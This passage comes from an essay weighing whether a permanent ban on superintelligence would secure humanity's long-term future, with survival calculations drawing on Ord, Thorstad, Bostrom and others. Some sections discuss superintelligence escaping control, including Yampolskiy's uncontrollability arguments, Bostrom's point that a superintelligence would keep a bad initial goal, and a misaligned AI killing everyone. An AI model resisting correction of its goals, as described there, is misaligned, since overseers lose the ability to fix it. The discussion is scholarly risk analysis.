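People can ask this question only if their ancestors survived, however unlikely that was, so humanity's long history could be misleading evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that if extinction usually came quickly, most species that survived to ask the question would have developed science unusually early and would look back on a short history. When they model the development of science as a single chance event, their strictest limit for *Homo sapiens* rises by a factor of only about 1.2. Their limits fail only if science needs an almost fixed and very long time to develop, which they find implausible. They also compare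 their limits with the survival of *Homo erectus* for more than 1.7 million years and with the fossil record, which shows only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, raises a more serious difficulty. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival show that scattered bands of hunters could live through volcanic eruptions, but modern civilisation depends on power grids and worldwide trade, and civilisation of any kind is only about 10,000 years old. A natural disaster might destroy civilisation while leaving many people alive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept part of this point and mention that a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

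Baum's objection matters for a ban because a collapse that reduced people to hunting would leave no one able to enforce it. The collapse would also remove the chip factories, so the survivors would be safe from superintelligence until they rebuilt an industrial society, but by then they might have forgotten why their ancestors feared it.

### Ord's estimates of the other dangers

No comparable record exists for dangers that people have created. The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote the study of natural extinction. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he gives his own judgement of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

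| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pandemics that arise naturally | 1 in 10,000 |
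| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord intends these figures to show the right order of magnitude, and writes that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA (2020) thinks that even this is too confident, and that for some dangers the order of magnitude may be wrong. He was also surprised by how high Ord put the risk from "unforeseen" and "other" dangers, which make up more than half of the risk that doesn't come from AI. These estimates are also the hardest to check, because no one can collect evidence about an unforeseen danger.

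In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord declined to give new risk estimates because none of the old ones had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the world was no longer on the path of highest emissions and scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought the nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on disarmament. He saw large changes in both directions for the risks from pandemics and AI.

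Ord doesn't give a total risk without AI, but we can calculate one from his figures. If the total risk is 1 in 6, the AI risk is 1 in 10, and the AI risk is independent of the others, the chance of surviving everything else is (5/6) / (9/10), or 92.6 per cent, which leaves a risk of 7.4 per cent. Adding up his separate figures for the other risks gives about 9 per cent instead, an unsurprising difference because he rounded so heavily.

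The risk in a world with an AI ban would differ somewhat from both figures, because AI affects the other dangers. Ord worries that language models will help malicious people make diseases. A strict ban would reduce that risk, but it might also deny people some of the tools for detecting a new disease or designing a vaccine.

### The odds of surviving a hundred centuries

At a constant risk, the odds of survival are as follows.

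| Risk per century | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 690,000 years |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 69,000 years |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 6,900 years |
| 7.4% | 46% | 0.05% | 900 years |

If the risk stays at 9 per cent a century, humanity's chance of surviving ten thousand years is about 0.01 per cent. Leaving out the "unforeseen" and "other" dangers would cut the risk to about 3.7 per cent a century, but the chance of survival would still be only about 2 per cent. A permanent ban therefore offers a long future only if the non-AI risks are much lower than Ord thinks, or if they fall.

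The danger may well fall over time. Ord's figure of 1 in 6 is for one particular century, and there's no reason why the danger should be the same in the year 7000. Suppose it starts at 7.4 per cent. If it falls by a tenth each century, humanity has about a 47 per cent chance of surviving ten thousand years, and if it halves each century the chance is 86 per cent. But if it falls by only a hundredth each century, the chance is less than 1 per cent. The danger could also rise, as equipment for making diseases becomes cheaper and more people learn to use it.

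Uncertainty about a constant risk also improves the odds, just as uncertainty about q did for a ban that lapses. If the risk per century is fixed, and equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 14.8 per cent, it averages 7.4 per cent, but the chance of surviving ten thousand years is nearly 50 per cent. So the bottom row of the table isn't a forecast, even for someone who agrees with Ord about this century.

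### The time of perils

Many people who think humanity is in great danger also believe the danger will pass. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls this the time of perils hypothesis. On this view, existential risk will stay high for a few centuries and then, if humanity survives, drop permanently to a low level. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false.

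The philosopher David Thorstad's target is the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than anything else. If each century is worth v and the risk is always r, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) / r.

If the risk of existential catastrophe is 20 per cent in every century, the future is worth only four centuries in expectation. Eliminating this century's risk would add no more than one, because the next century's risk would be just as high. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists ignoring this background risk among the errors that inflate the value of preventing catastrophes. An AI ban would protect a future with an expected length of 12.5 centuries if the other risks stay at 7.4 per cent per century, or nearly a thousand centuries if they are 0.1 per cent.

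The time of perils hypothesis avoids this result only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20 per cent per century during the perilous period and 0.1 per cent per century afterwards. The cut is worth 16 times as much as the present century if the period lasts two centuries, but only a tenth as much as the present century if it lasts fifty.

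He then examines three ways the perils might end. The first is that people become wiser, as the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped, but Thorstad finds that nobody has explained how this would happen or why it would reduce the danger so much. The second is more international unity, which would help because each government would take into account the harm to everyone, not only its own citizens. But several countries already contain at least a twentieth of the world's population, so he estimates that uniting them with the rest would make preventing catastrophe at most twenty times more important to them.

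They might also become richer. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, consumption increases existential risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but he points out that the gravest dangers come from new technology rather than consumption. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids from Earth could also steer them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country would prefer to let others pay.

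Finally, people might settle other planets. That would help protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all such natural risks at 1 in 10,000 this century, so removing them would hardly change the total risk. Settling other planets would protect much less against a hostile AI or a deliberately spread disease.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside a fourth possibility, that AI will end the perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every existential risk. He says this raises conceptual and empirical questions too difficult to address in a single paper. Riley Harris summarised a later version of Thorstad's argument, *High risk, low reward* (2023). One commenter on the summary complained that advanced AI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils, so an argument that omits it attacks a straw man. Another replied that the idea of a godlike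 AI that fixes everything is unproven, but later agreed that it deserved more than a footnote.

The omission matters because a permanent ban would close off the one exit Thorstad doesn't discuss and leave only exits he doubts. If he is right to doubt them and the other risks are as high as Ord thinks, a permanent ban would probably fail to give humanity a long future.

But Thorstad sets a higher standard than a ban's supporters need. He asks whether the risk will fall far enough to make the future astronomically valuable, which requires a drop of several orders of magnitude. If the risk fell only twentyfold, from 7.4 to 0.37 per cent a century, humanity would have a 69 per cent chance of surviving ten thousand years. Thorstad also remarks, in discussing Aschenbrenner, that slower technological growth might achieve much of the reduction in risk. A ban broad enough to keep AI expensive would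 slow a good deal of other research, so it might also reduce the danger from new weapons, but it would delay defences against existing ones.

Supporters could also reject the premise that other dangers are high. Someone who thinks that AI is the only serious threat, and that all other risks add up to 0.1 per cent a century, doesn't need to assume that a time of perils will end. On that view, a ban that holds gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years.

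### Would a world that can ban AI be safer in other ways?

The survival odds above depend on the assumption that the ban and the other dangers are unrelated. But a world that could prevent superintelligence for ten thousand years would have to be unusually good at cooperation, inspection and punishment, and it might use the same abilities to stop nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Ord hopes for a similar condition, which he calls existential security, where norms, treaties and institutions keep every existential risk low. He expects it to take decades to build, and doesn't say it requires superintelligence.

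Suppose there is one chance in five that humanity builds institutions this strong, and that they hold the other risks to 0.1 per cent a century. Otherwise the risks stay at 7.4 per cent a century. The overall chance of surviving ten thousand years is then 18 per cent, nearly all of it from the worlds with strong institutions. Those are also the worlds where an AI ban would be most likely to last. So if we learned that a ban had lasted until the year 9000, we should think it much more likely that people had controlled the other dangers too.

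Some ways to limit outbreaks of disease are already known. Ord describes machines that can sequence all the genetic material in a wastewater sample, which can reveal a new disease before anyone has symptoms. Better air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could stop many diseases from spreading indoors. These measures work against a wide range of diseases and require little effort from the public. None of them obviously depends on superintelligence or on monitoring what people do at home.

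It is less clear how much an AI ban would itself help. An inspector who counts chips won't notice someone growing a virus, and a government might agree to give up superintelligence but not its nuclear weapons. Enforcing the ban could cause a war, since the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares drafted allows its parties to bomb a country that tries to build superintelligence. If enforcement required a worldwide police state and that state never ended, it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Ord's "other" dangers include dystopias of this kind, so a police state that enforced the ban might lower one risk in his table and raise another.

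The Covid pandemic was a discouraging test of how people respond to a shared threat. Ord had expected a clear and present danger to unite humanity, but he observed that the unity lasted only a few months before people divided along the usual national and political lines. He also mentions a hypothesis that the health agencies he had admired performed badly because they had lost the necessary skills over decades without a serious test. An agency that successfully prevented superintelligence would face that problem for far longer.

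### Fewer people and fewer ideas

Humanity could also dwindle without any disaster. In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that the world's population will peak this century and then shrink, and that nothing guarantees it will level off. If women had 1.6 children on average, instead of the roughly 2.1 needed to replace each generation, each generation would be about three-quarters the size of the last. At that rate, a population of ten billion would fall to ten million in about 25 generations, or roughly 700 years, and would disappear long before ten thousand years had passed.

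In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones, also an economist, modelled how such a decline would affect progress. In his models, people discover the ideas that raise living standards, so a shrinking population produces fewer and fewer ideas. Living standards eventually stop rising, while the population keeps shrinking towards zero. In a simple model of this kind, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If knowledge now grows by 1 per cent a year and the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, knowledge would never reach three times its present level.

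A world of ten million people could hardly run a modern chip industry, which would help the enforcers of a permanent ban, who need progress towards cheap AI to be extremely slow. But so few people would also be less able to stop a pandemic or deflect an asteroid, and a local disaster could kill a larger share of them. AI systems that did research might make up for the missing scientists, but a ban that begins at the human level would forbid many such systems.

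Extinction through low birth rates alone still seems unlikely, because some groups have many more children than others. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, a Protestant community whose women had an average of nine children, according to a source from 1985. The group grew even though many members left. A community of 100,000 that grew by a fifth every generation would reach ten billion in 63 generations, or less than 2,000 years. Bostrom suggests that if social and economic conditions stayed as they are, the old fear of overpopulation would eventually come true. High birth rates may not last that long in any community, but over ten thousand years only a few communities would have to sustain them.

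### Would the survivors still want what the ban protects?

Hanson has argued in recent essays that modern culture is drifting in a harmful direction. In the past, he says, the world had many small cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to die out or copy their neighbours. Now a few very large cultures change their customs quickly, and little weeds out the bad changes. He regards low birth rates as the clearest symptom of this drift, and expects insular religious groups with high birth rates to replace the present majority unless something changes.

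*The Future of Human Evolution*, a 2004 essay by Bostrom, raises the more general worry that evolution rewards whatever reproduces best, which may not include humour, art, love or even consciousness. Bostrom thought only a single authority at the highest level of world government could reliably steer evolution away from that outcome. His most extreme cases involve minds that run on computers and can copy themselves in moments, so a strict ban on advanced AI might prevent many of them. Biological evolution is much slower, although the ability to digest milk as an adult spread through several populations within the past ten thousand years.

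Drift is harder to count as a loss than extinction. People today hold beliefs that would have horrified most of their ancestors, and generally consider this an improvement. To stop all such change, a government would have to lock in its founders' values, including their mistakes. But some drift could end the ban. A later culture might value wealth or military glory above safety, or worship the idea of a superior mind. The people who adopt a ban can do something to protect their descendants' survival, but they have far less control over whether those descendants will still want humans to do their own thinking.

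## Does a good long-term future need a friendly superintelligence?

Humanity could survive for ten thousand years under a ban and still have a poor future, with diseases it still can't cure and governments still preparing for war. Some people think only a friendly superintelligence could give our descendants something much better. If they are right, supporting a ban for the sake of a flourishing future is self-defeating, even if the ban works perfectly.

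People who say that a good long-term future needs a friendly superintelligence may mean that humans will never cooperate well enough unless a superintelligence makes them. They may mean that without one, humans can't reach technological maturity, the state in which a civilisation has nearly all the capabilities that physics allows. Or they may make the boldest claim, that most of the future's potential value depends on superintelligence. Any of these could be true while the others are false. A world government might solve cooperation problems without ever curing cancer. And someone who thinks the best life is a simple one can agree that only superintelligence leads to technological maturity, and not mind if humans never reach it.

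### Will competition destroy what people value?

In 2014 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that competition gradually destroys everything people care about. He calls this process Moloch, after the god of child sacrifice in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In one of his examples, a few rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their free time making art. They breed until the island can't feed them all. Rats that give up art to look for food leave more descendants, and after enough generations no rat makes art. None of them wanted this, but a rat that kept making art would have starved sooner.

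Alexander sees the same pattern in arms races and in factories with cruel working conditions. When people compete for one thing, somebody can gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value, and their rivals then have to make the same sacrifice or lose. In the end they have all made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead.

He thinks four things have limited the damage so far. Resources have sometimes been so plentiful that people could waste effort on art and philosophy. Bodies have limits, so a slave-owner who starves his workers gets less work out of them. Companies and politicians have to please customers and voters. And people can make agreements and punish anyone who breaks them.

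Alexander expects technology to weaken all four restraints on competition. Minds that can copy themselves would soon use up any surplus, and robots don't need rest. A company that needs no human workers has no commercial reason to treat them well, and no agreement would bind a machine more powerful than everyone trying to enforce it. A community that isolated itself to protect its values would lose to less scrupulous outsiders. He concludes that the only lasting remedy is something that cares about human values and is powerful enough to prevent harmful competition everywhere. He hopes a friendly superintelligence could do that.

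Hanson replied that competition has governed life on Earth for four billion years without destroying all value, and that the hundred billion human lives so far seem on average to have been worth living. He accepts that competition will change our descendants' values, but he wouldn't find it terrible enough to risk everything to prevent if, for example, most of them lost interest in music. He is more afraid of a single AI that rules everything, because it might decay, destroy itself or stop people from settling distant worlds. He would rather people test new institutions on a small scale, so that others can copy the ones that work.

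Alexander's argument is about what happens once minds can copy themselves in moments, and four billion years of biology are weak evidence about that. But human competition is also less ruthless than competition on his island. He discusses the Quiverfull, Christians who aim to have very large families. They have calculated that if 2 per cent of the population had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, that group would grow to half the population within three generations. However, about 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. If that happened to the Quiverfull, only 1.6 of the eight children would stay, too few to replace their parents. The children who leave are choosing a life they prefer over one that would produce more descendants.

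A worldwide ban would also prevent much of what Alexander fears. Without advanced AI, nobody could copy minds at will, and companies would still need workers. His objection to walled communities wouldn't apply either, because a worldwide ban would have no outsiders.

The ban would require more cooperation than people have ever managed, so Alexander's argument is mainly a reason to expect it to fail. If the ban lasted, some 400 generations would have given up an enormous competitive advantage, and it would be hard to argue that people can't cooperate without a superintelligence.

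Even if only a single authority can stop harmful competition, that authority might be a human government. It would have to avoid both collapse and tyranny for thousands of years. Alexander thinks a monarch stands outside the competition and so could restrain it, but he warns that putting one ruler in charge of everything risks producing a Stalin. One of his readers objected that monarchs do have rivals, because they depend on generals and officials who might replace them. A superintelligence wouldn't need such supporters, which would make it better at restraining competition but also much harder to remove.

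### Could people reach technological maturity on their own?

The claim about technology owes much to Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which says that superintelligence may be the last invention people need to make. He expects it to quickly develop almost every technology we can now foresee, because it would be better at research than any human. These technologies include cures for ageing and disease, interstellar probes that build copies of themselves, and weapons able to disarm a nuclear power safely. He finds it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help solve.

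This is a weaker claim than saying that people need a superintelligence to solve these problems, since they might solve them more slowly by themselves. Bostrom has a different argument for building one. He thinks that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take the risk anyway. The question for him is then whether to take it before or after other dangerous inventions, such as advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom).

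Suppose nanotechnology has a chance N of destroying humanity and superintelligence has a chance S. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is

1 − (1 − N)(1 − S).

If superintelligence comes first and is friendly, it can remove the danger from nanotechnology, leaving only the risk from superintelligence itself. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both risks. With a 20 per cent risk from nanotechnology and a 30 per cent risk from superintelligence, the total risk is 44 per cent if nanotechnology comes first and 30 per cent if superintelligence does. Bostrom concludes that humanity should develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

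If a permanent ban holds, his premise that somebody will eventually build superintelligence is false. The risk in this example is then N alone, or 20 per cent, lower than either of the others. The calculation changes if many dangers remain for thousands of years, because even small risks then add up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) add in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress can lower the total risk by shortening the time a civilisation spends at each dangerous level of technology, though they mean progress in all fields at once.

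In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) came closer to arguing that superintelligence is necessary. He suspected that in practice humanity must either become smarter or die out, although he admitted that the argument had logical holes. But people might become smarter through biotechnology, which he and Soares now prefer as the way out of a ban. In that case, humanity would need greater intelligence but not superintelligent machines.

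The obvious objection to these claims is that ten thousand years is a very long time. Modern science has produced vaccines, computers and spacecraft in only about 400 years. With twenty-five times as long, people might cure ageing and reach the stars without help from machines cleverer than themselves.

How far they would get depends on whether discoveries become harder to make. Suppose the number of researchers stays fixed and knowledge now grows by a share g each year, but its growth slows as it accumulates. If the growth rate is proportional to K^−b, where K is the amount of knowledge and b measures how quickly discoveries get harder, then after t years knowledge will have multiplied by

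(1 + bgt)^(1/b).

If g is 1 per cent and b is 1, each doubling of knowledge halves its growth rate, and after ten thousand years people would know about a hundred times as much as they do now. If b is 3 instead, each doubling cuts the growth rate to an eighth, and they would know less than seven times as much. Even a millionfold increase in research would then multiply knowledge by only about 670 over the same period. So if discoveries get harder that quickly, human science would achieve far less than a superintelligence could, but the superintelligence might also achieve less than Bostrom expects.

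Nobody knows the right value of b, and it's hard to say what cures or spacecraft "seven times as much knowledge" would produce. Still, the model shows that ten thousand years of work might not be enough. It also assumes a steady supply of researchers, which a shrinking population couldn't provide.

Scientific progress by humans could also undermine the ban, since engineers in a technologically mature civilisation would presumably find it easy to build a superintelligence. The ban would then last only if people who could easily break it kept choosing not to, or if somebody watched them closely enough to stop them.

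### Would AI tools be enough?

People might still have AI tools to help with this science under a ban on superintelligence. Aguirre argues that such tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". He says the world already has physicists, biologists and chemists, who need better instruments rather than replacements. Narrow systems can be very powerful for their size. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023. Aguirre would also let people combine several limited systems into a highly capable one, as long as humans can follow and control what it does.

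He concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer this way, and calls this "a real cost". He also admits in a footnote that it is hard to keep an AI limited, because engineers who push very hard for any one of intelligence, generality or autonomy tend to get more of the other two. He asks whether people could manage such powerful tools and answers "a clear...maybe".

Aguirre doesn't claim that tools could do everything a superintelligence could. If tools can't provide some great benefit, he thinks that people should wait until they can build AGI safely, and that almost everyone will still share the reward. That is a good answer for him because he leaves open the possibility of building AGI later. Someone who wants a permanent ban has to accept that humanity will never have whatever tools can't provide.

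Someone who wants to stop all transformative AI can't give this answer either, because tools as powerful as Aguirre hopes for would probably count as transformative. They must either expect human science to do well without such tools or argue that people don't need the results.

### Is permanent stagnation as bad as extinction?

In 2013 Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four kinds. Humanity could go extinct. It could reach technological maturity in an irredeemably flawed way, or reach it in a good way and then ruin what it had achieved. In the fourth kind, which he calls permanent stagnation, humanity survives for a long time but its technology always stays far below what is possible.

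Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes anything that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential for a desirable future, so it can put a world full of living people in the same category as a dead one, strange as that seems. If nearly all of that potential depends on technology people don't yet have, a civilisation that never gets that technology loses nearly everything, even if its members are content. To conclude that a ban would have this effect, one also has to believe that human science and AI tools would stall far below the limit, and that the missing technology would have made the future much better.

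Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice*. He says people might want a world that completely renounces further technological progress, but he counts it as a dystopia because natural dangers would eventually destroy it. He also thinks humanity's problem is a lack of wisdom more than an excess of technology. But a ban on superintelligence renounces only one technology, and a civilisation that could still deflect asteroids wouldn't be the dystopia he describes.

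Barnett used this line of thought against longtermists who favour a ban with no end date. He argued that a government stable enough to hold back AI for centuries might teach its people to see stagnation as natural and desirable, so that they never lift the ban and some disaster eventually kills them. He found it "somewhat paradoxical" that people who worry about existential catastrophe support a policy with a significant chance of causing one, though he wrote that he didn't find these scenarios particularly plausible. His objection applies to anyone who wants a permanent ban or ignores the chance that a ban will become permanent. A longtermist who thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone can reply that the ban is the smaller of two existential risks.

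A 2025 essay addressed to longtermists compares extinction with stagnation. In one future, misaligned AI kills everyone this century, so the future is worth nothing. In the other, people are too afraid of AI to develop it, and they live on Earth about as well as they do now for another 100,000 years, until a volcano or an asteroid kills them. The writer supposes that they achieve a billionth of what was possible. Compared with a future that achieves, say, half of humanity's potential, stagnation then loses about as much as extinction.

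The figure of a billionth is only illustrative. A population of ten billion lasting 100,000 years would have 10^15 years of life in total. For that to be a billionth of the potential, the potential would have to be 10^24 years of life, or the equivalent in quality. The same population lasting a billion years on Earth would still have only 10^19, so the remaining factor of 100,000 would have to come from settling space, from digital minds or from far better lives. The assumption that natural disasters will kill everyone within 100,000 years is also pessimistic, because the study by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggests that humans would probably last several times longer if nature were the only threat.

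If success achieves half of humanity's potential and failure achieves nothing, by these numbers building superintelligence has a higher expected value than a permanent ban whenever the chance of success is above two in a billion. The writer doesn't recommend acting on this result, which would mean preferring an almost certain death to a comfortable 100,000 years. Some philosophers would accept that choice, but most people would take it as evidence that something is wrong with multiplying such large values by such small chances.

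The writer's milder proposal is to develop beneficial AI while building safeguards against the harmful kinds, and to remember that a pause makes stagnation more likely. This is compatible with a long pause. If superintelligence is worth a billion times as much as anything else, we should wait for better odds, and the only unforgivable mistakes are to fail at building it and to rule it out forever.

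The essay's argument that a good future needs AI is also weaker than it first appears. The writer says that AI could speed up projects that would otherwise take "millennia of cumulative effort", but a civilisation under a permanent ban would have millennia to complete them. The writer also grants that a prosperous future may not need every benefit on the list, and claims only that such a future is so unlikely without AI that it is practically infeasible.

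### Does a good future have to be vast?

The figure of a billionth depends on the impersonal view, which counts the good of people who may or may not come to exist. It also depends on adding up that good without limit. Bostrom once estimated that the universe could hold 10^58 digital people. Torres sees no tragedy if they never exist, and claims in the Truthdig essay that most people would agree.

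Torres also objects to technological maturity as a measure of success. Bostrom defines it as the point at which the economy is about as productive, and people control nature about as fully, as is feasible. Torres calls this a narrowly Western ideal and says the people who promote it hardly consider what Muslims, feminists or disabled people might want from the future, or what would be good for other animals. Torres thinks every imagined utopia leaves somebody out, and that this one might leave out most of humanity.

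A defender of technological maturity can answer that it is only a means. It gives people options they would otherwise lack, such as curing a child's leukaemia, and they can still choose to live simply. This is partly right, but powerful technology also changes what people can choose. If Alexander is right about competition, a community that wants to live simply may not survive beside others that use every capability they have.

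Other ideas of a good future are much older than the debate about AI. In 1848 the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a society whose wealth and population had stopped growing could go on improving in culture, morality and what he called the art of living. He also expected useful inventions to continue, mostly to reduce how much people had to work. Mill thought such a society would be a considerable improvement on the England of his day, though by Bostrom's standard it might be stagnant.

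But someone can reject the idea of a vast future and still think that superintelligence would make an ordinary one much better, for example by curing dementia. They would consider the gain large, but far less than a billionfold. For four ideas of a good future, the table shows how likely success must be for building superintelligence to be better than a permanent ban. These thresholds are calculated assuming that failure means extinction, that extinction has a value of zero, and that the ban lasts as long as humanity does.

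| What makes a future good | Chance of success needed to prefer building |
|---|---|
| Total wellbeing across the universe, with the 2025 essay's figures | 2 in 1 billion |
| Total wellbeing on Earth, if superintelligence extends 100,000 years of life to a billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Quality of life, if superintelligence would double it | 1 in 2 |
| Humans doing their own thinking and running their own affairs | No chance is high enough |

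People could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree completely about a permanent ban. The claim that a good future needs superintelligence is very plausible on the view in the top row and false on the view in the bottom row. Nobody has settled which view is right, so a permanent ban would impose one answer on everyone who comes later, as would building a superintelligence that filled the galaxy with digital minds.

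### What if friendly superintelligence is impossible?

All these comparisons assume that a friendly superintelligence could exist. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence, however long they work on it. He gives his reasons in papers and in a 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*.

In one of his arguments, Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car obeys literally, it may stop in the middle of a motorway. If it works out that the passenger wants a toilet, it will drive on to the next rest area. A car that understood the passenger's interests even better might take them to the gym without being asked, because they need the exercise. Yampolskiy concludes that people become safer only as they give up control, so they can't have both in full.

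He also draws on results from mathematics and computer science. No general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way, so he doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe. People also could not predict exactly what it would do, because they would need to be as intelligent as it is. A superintelligence would act constantly and indefinitely, and a single serious mistake could be fatal. He compares the hope of perfect safety under these conditions to the search for a perpetual-motion machine.

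Perhaps the best reply is that a superintelligence can be friendly without anyone controlling it. Yampolskiy's passenger loses control of the car but comes to no harm. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence whose top goal is friendliness would have a reason to keep that goal, just as a true friend wouldn't take a pill that made them want to hurt you. If he is right, its builders would have to get the goal right once, rather than overrule a more intelligent mind forever. Aguirre calls superhuman AI of the present kind uncontrollable, but he allows that people might one day let machines run the world if they could convince themselves that the machines would treat them well.

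The mathematical results are also less discouraging than they sound. Engineers need a proof only about the program they intend to run, not a method that works for every possible program, and they can design that program to make the proof easier. They don't need to predict its every action, just as a beginner can safely predict that a chess champion will win without foreseeing the champion's moves. The total risk of a fatal mistake can also stay well below certainty if the risk falls quickly enough over time. If a superintelligence had a 1 per cent chance of failing fatally in its first century and the chance halved every century after that, the total would never exceed about 2 per cent.

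This reply makes a friendly superintelligence look possible, but it doesn't show how to build one. Bostrom's argument applies to a machine with a clearly defined top goal, whereas engineers train current systems on examples and can't read their goals from the billions of numbers that result. The same argument implies that a superintelligence with a bad initial goal would want to keep it. Yudkowsky (2006) warned in the draft of his chapter that the greatest danger of AI is "that people conclude too early that they understand it". His warning applies to confident proofs of friendliness, and perhaps also to confident proofs that friendliness is impossible.

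If Yampolskiy's conclusion about control also applies to friendliness, a friendly superintelligence can't exist, and claims that a good future needs one give no reason to oppose a permanent ban. If humanity needs one to cure every disease and settle the galaxy, it won't get those things with or without a ban. People would have to choose the best of the remaining futures, which could well include a permanent ban. The ban would also pass the test of evidence, because p(t), the probability that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe, would be too high at every later date. Hardly any other argument from danger supports a ban for all time.

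Most people are unsure whether friendly superintelligence is possible. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is, and that, if so, later generations would have a 50 per cent chance of finding a safe design without ever approving a dangerous one. A permanent ban then gives up a 5 per cent chance of success. With the 2025 essay's figures, that chance is worth 25 million times as much as everything the ban would preserve. But someone who thinks superintelligence would make life twice as good might accept losing a 5 per cent chance of that improvement to make sure that nobody tries and fails.

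## How does the cost of a long delay compare with the cost of never?

A ten-thousand-year ban would still leave billions of years in which people could benefit from a friendly superintelligence, which a permanent ban would rule out. How much that difference matters depends on whose good we count. On the impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, the delay itself would lose almost none of the possible value, while never building superintelligence may lose nearly all of it. On the person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, the two are about equally bad, because everyone alive today would die long before even the temporary ban ended.

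### Why ten million years can be a short delay

Bostrom estimated the impersonal cost of delay in 2003. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at about 10^13, and supposed that each could support ten billion people. If a life lasts roughly a century, then each century of delay in settling these stars means losing 10^23 potential lives, or more than ten trillion a second. He called this loss astronomical waste. If digital minds count as people, the figure rises to about 10^29 lives a second.

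Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour haste, because a delay loses a small share of the future and an existential catastrophe loses all or most of it. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1 per cent of the total, and cutting the chance of existential catastrophe by one percentage point saves about as much. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom thought that one percentage point could justify a delay of over ten million years. It justifies a longer delay when the chance of success is lower. If that chance is only 50 per cent, an extra percentage point raises the expected value by a fiftieth, which is worth about twenty million years of delay for every billion years that the stars last.

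Delay also has a cost because space is expanding ever faster and carrying distant galaxies away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. That region contains less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can observe, and it is shrinking. But the yearly loss is tiny as a share of what remains. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts it at "about one part in five billion". Over ten thousand years, the loss comes to

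10,000 / 5,000,000,000 = 0.000002,

or two parts in a million. If only superintelligence could take people to the stars, a permanent ban would lose 500,000 times as much. Barnett reports that the philosopher William MacAskill once suggested a pause of perhaps a million years, and even that would cost only 0.02 per cent. Ord warns that these limits assume the standard model of cosmology, which physicists may yet revise.

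According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the cost of expanding into space late, but writers now typically use it for the cost of failing to expand at all. The current usage tends to obscure the difference between the two costs.

### Barnett's objections

Barnett thinks Bostrom's argument depends on four assumptions, and he finds none of them overwhelmingly convincing:

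- Two galaxies full of people are twice as good as one.
- If everyone alive died painlessly and an equally good civilisation took over, nothing of value would be lost.
- A long delay doesn't change how good the eventual civilisation would be.
- Good things in the distant future count as much as good things now.

Dropping the first assumption makes both delay and a permanent ban look less harmful. If extra galaxies add little value, it hardly matters that some become unreachable, and it also matters less if humanity never leaves Earth.

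The last assumption matters more. If people discount the future by 0.01 per cent a year, something ten thousand years away counts for 37 per cent of its full value. At 1 per cent a year it counts for less than a trillionth of a trillionth, so a delay that long is practically as bad as never. Bostrom stated this condition himself. He thought his conclusion could hold with some discounting and some decline in the value of extra people, but he didn't claim it would hold however large either was.

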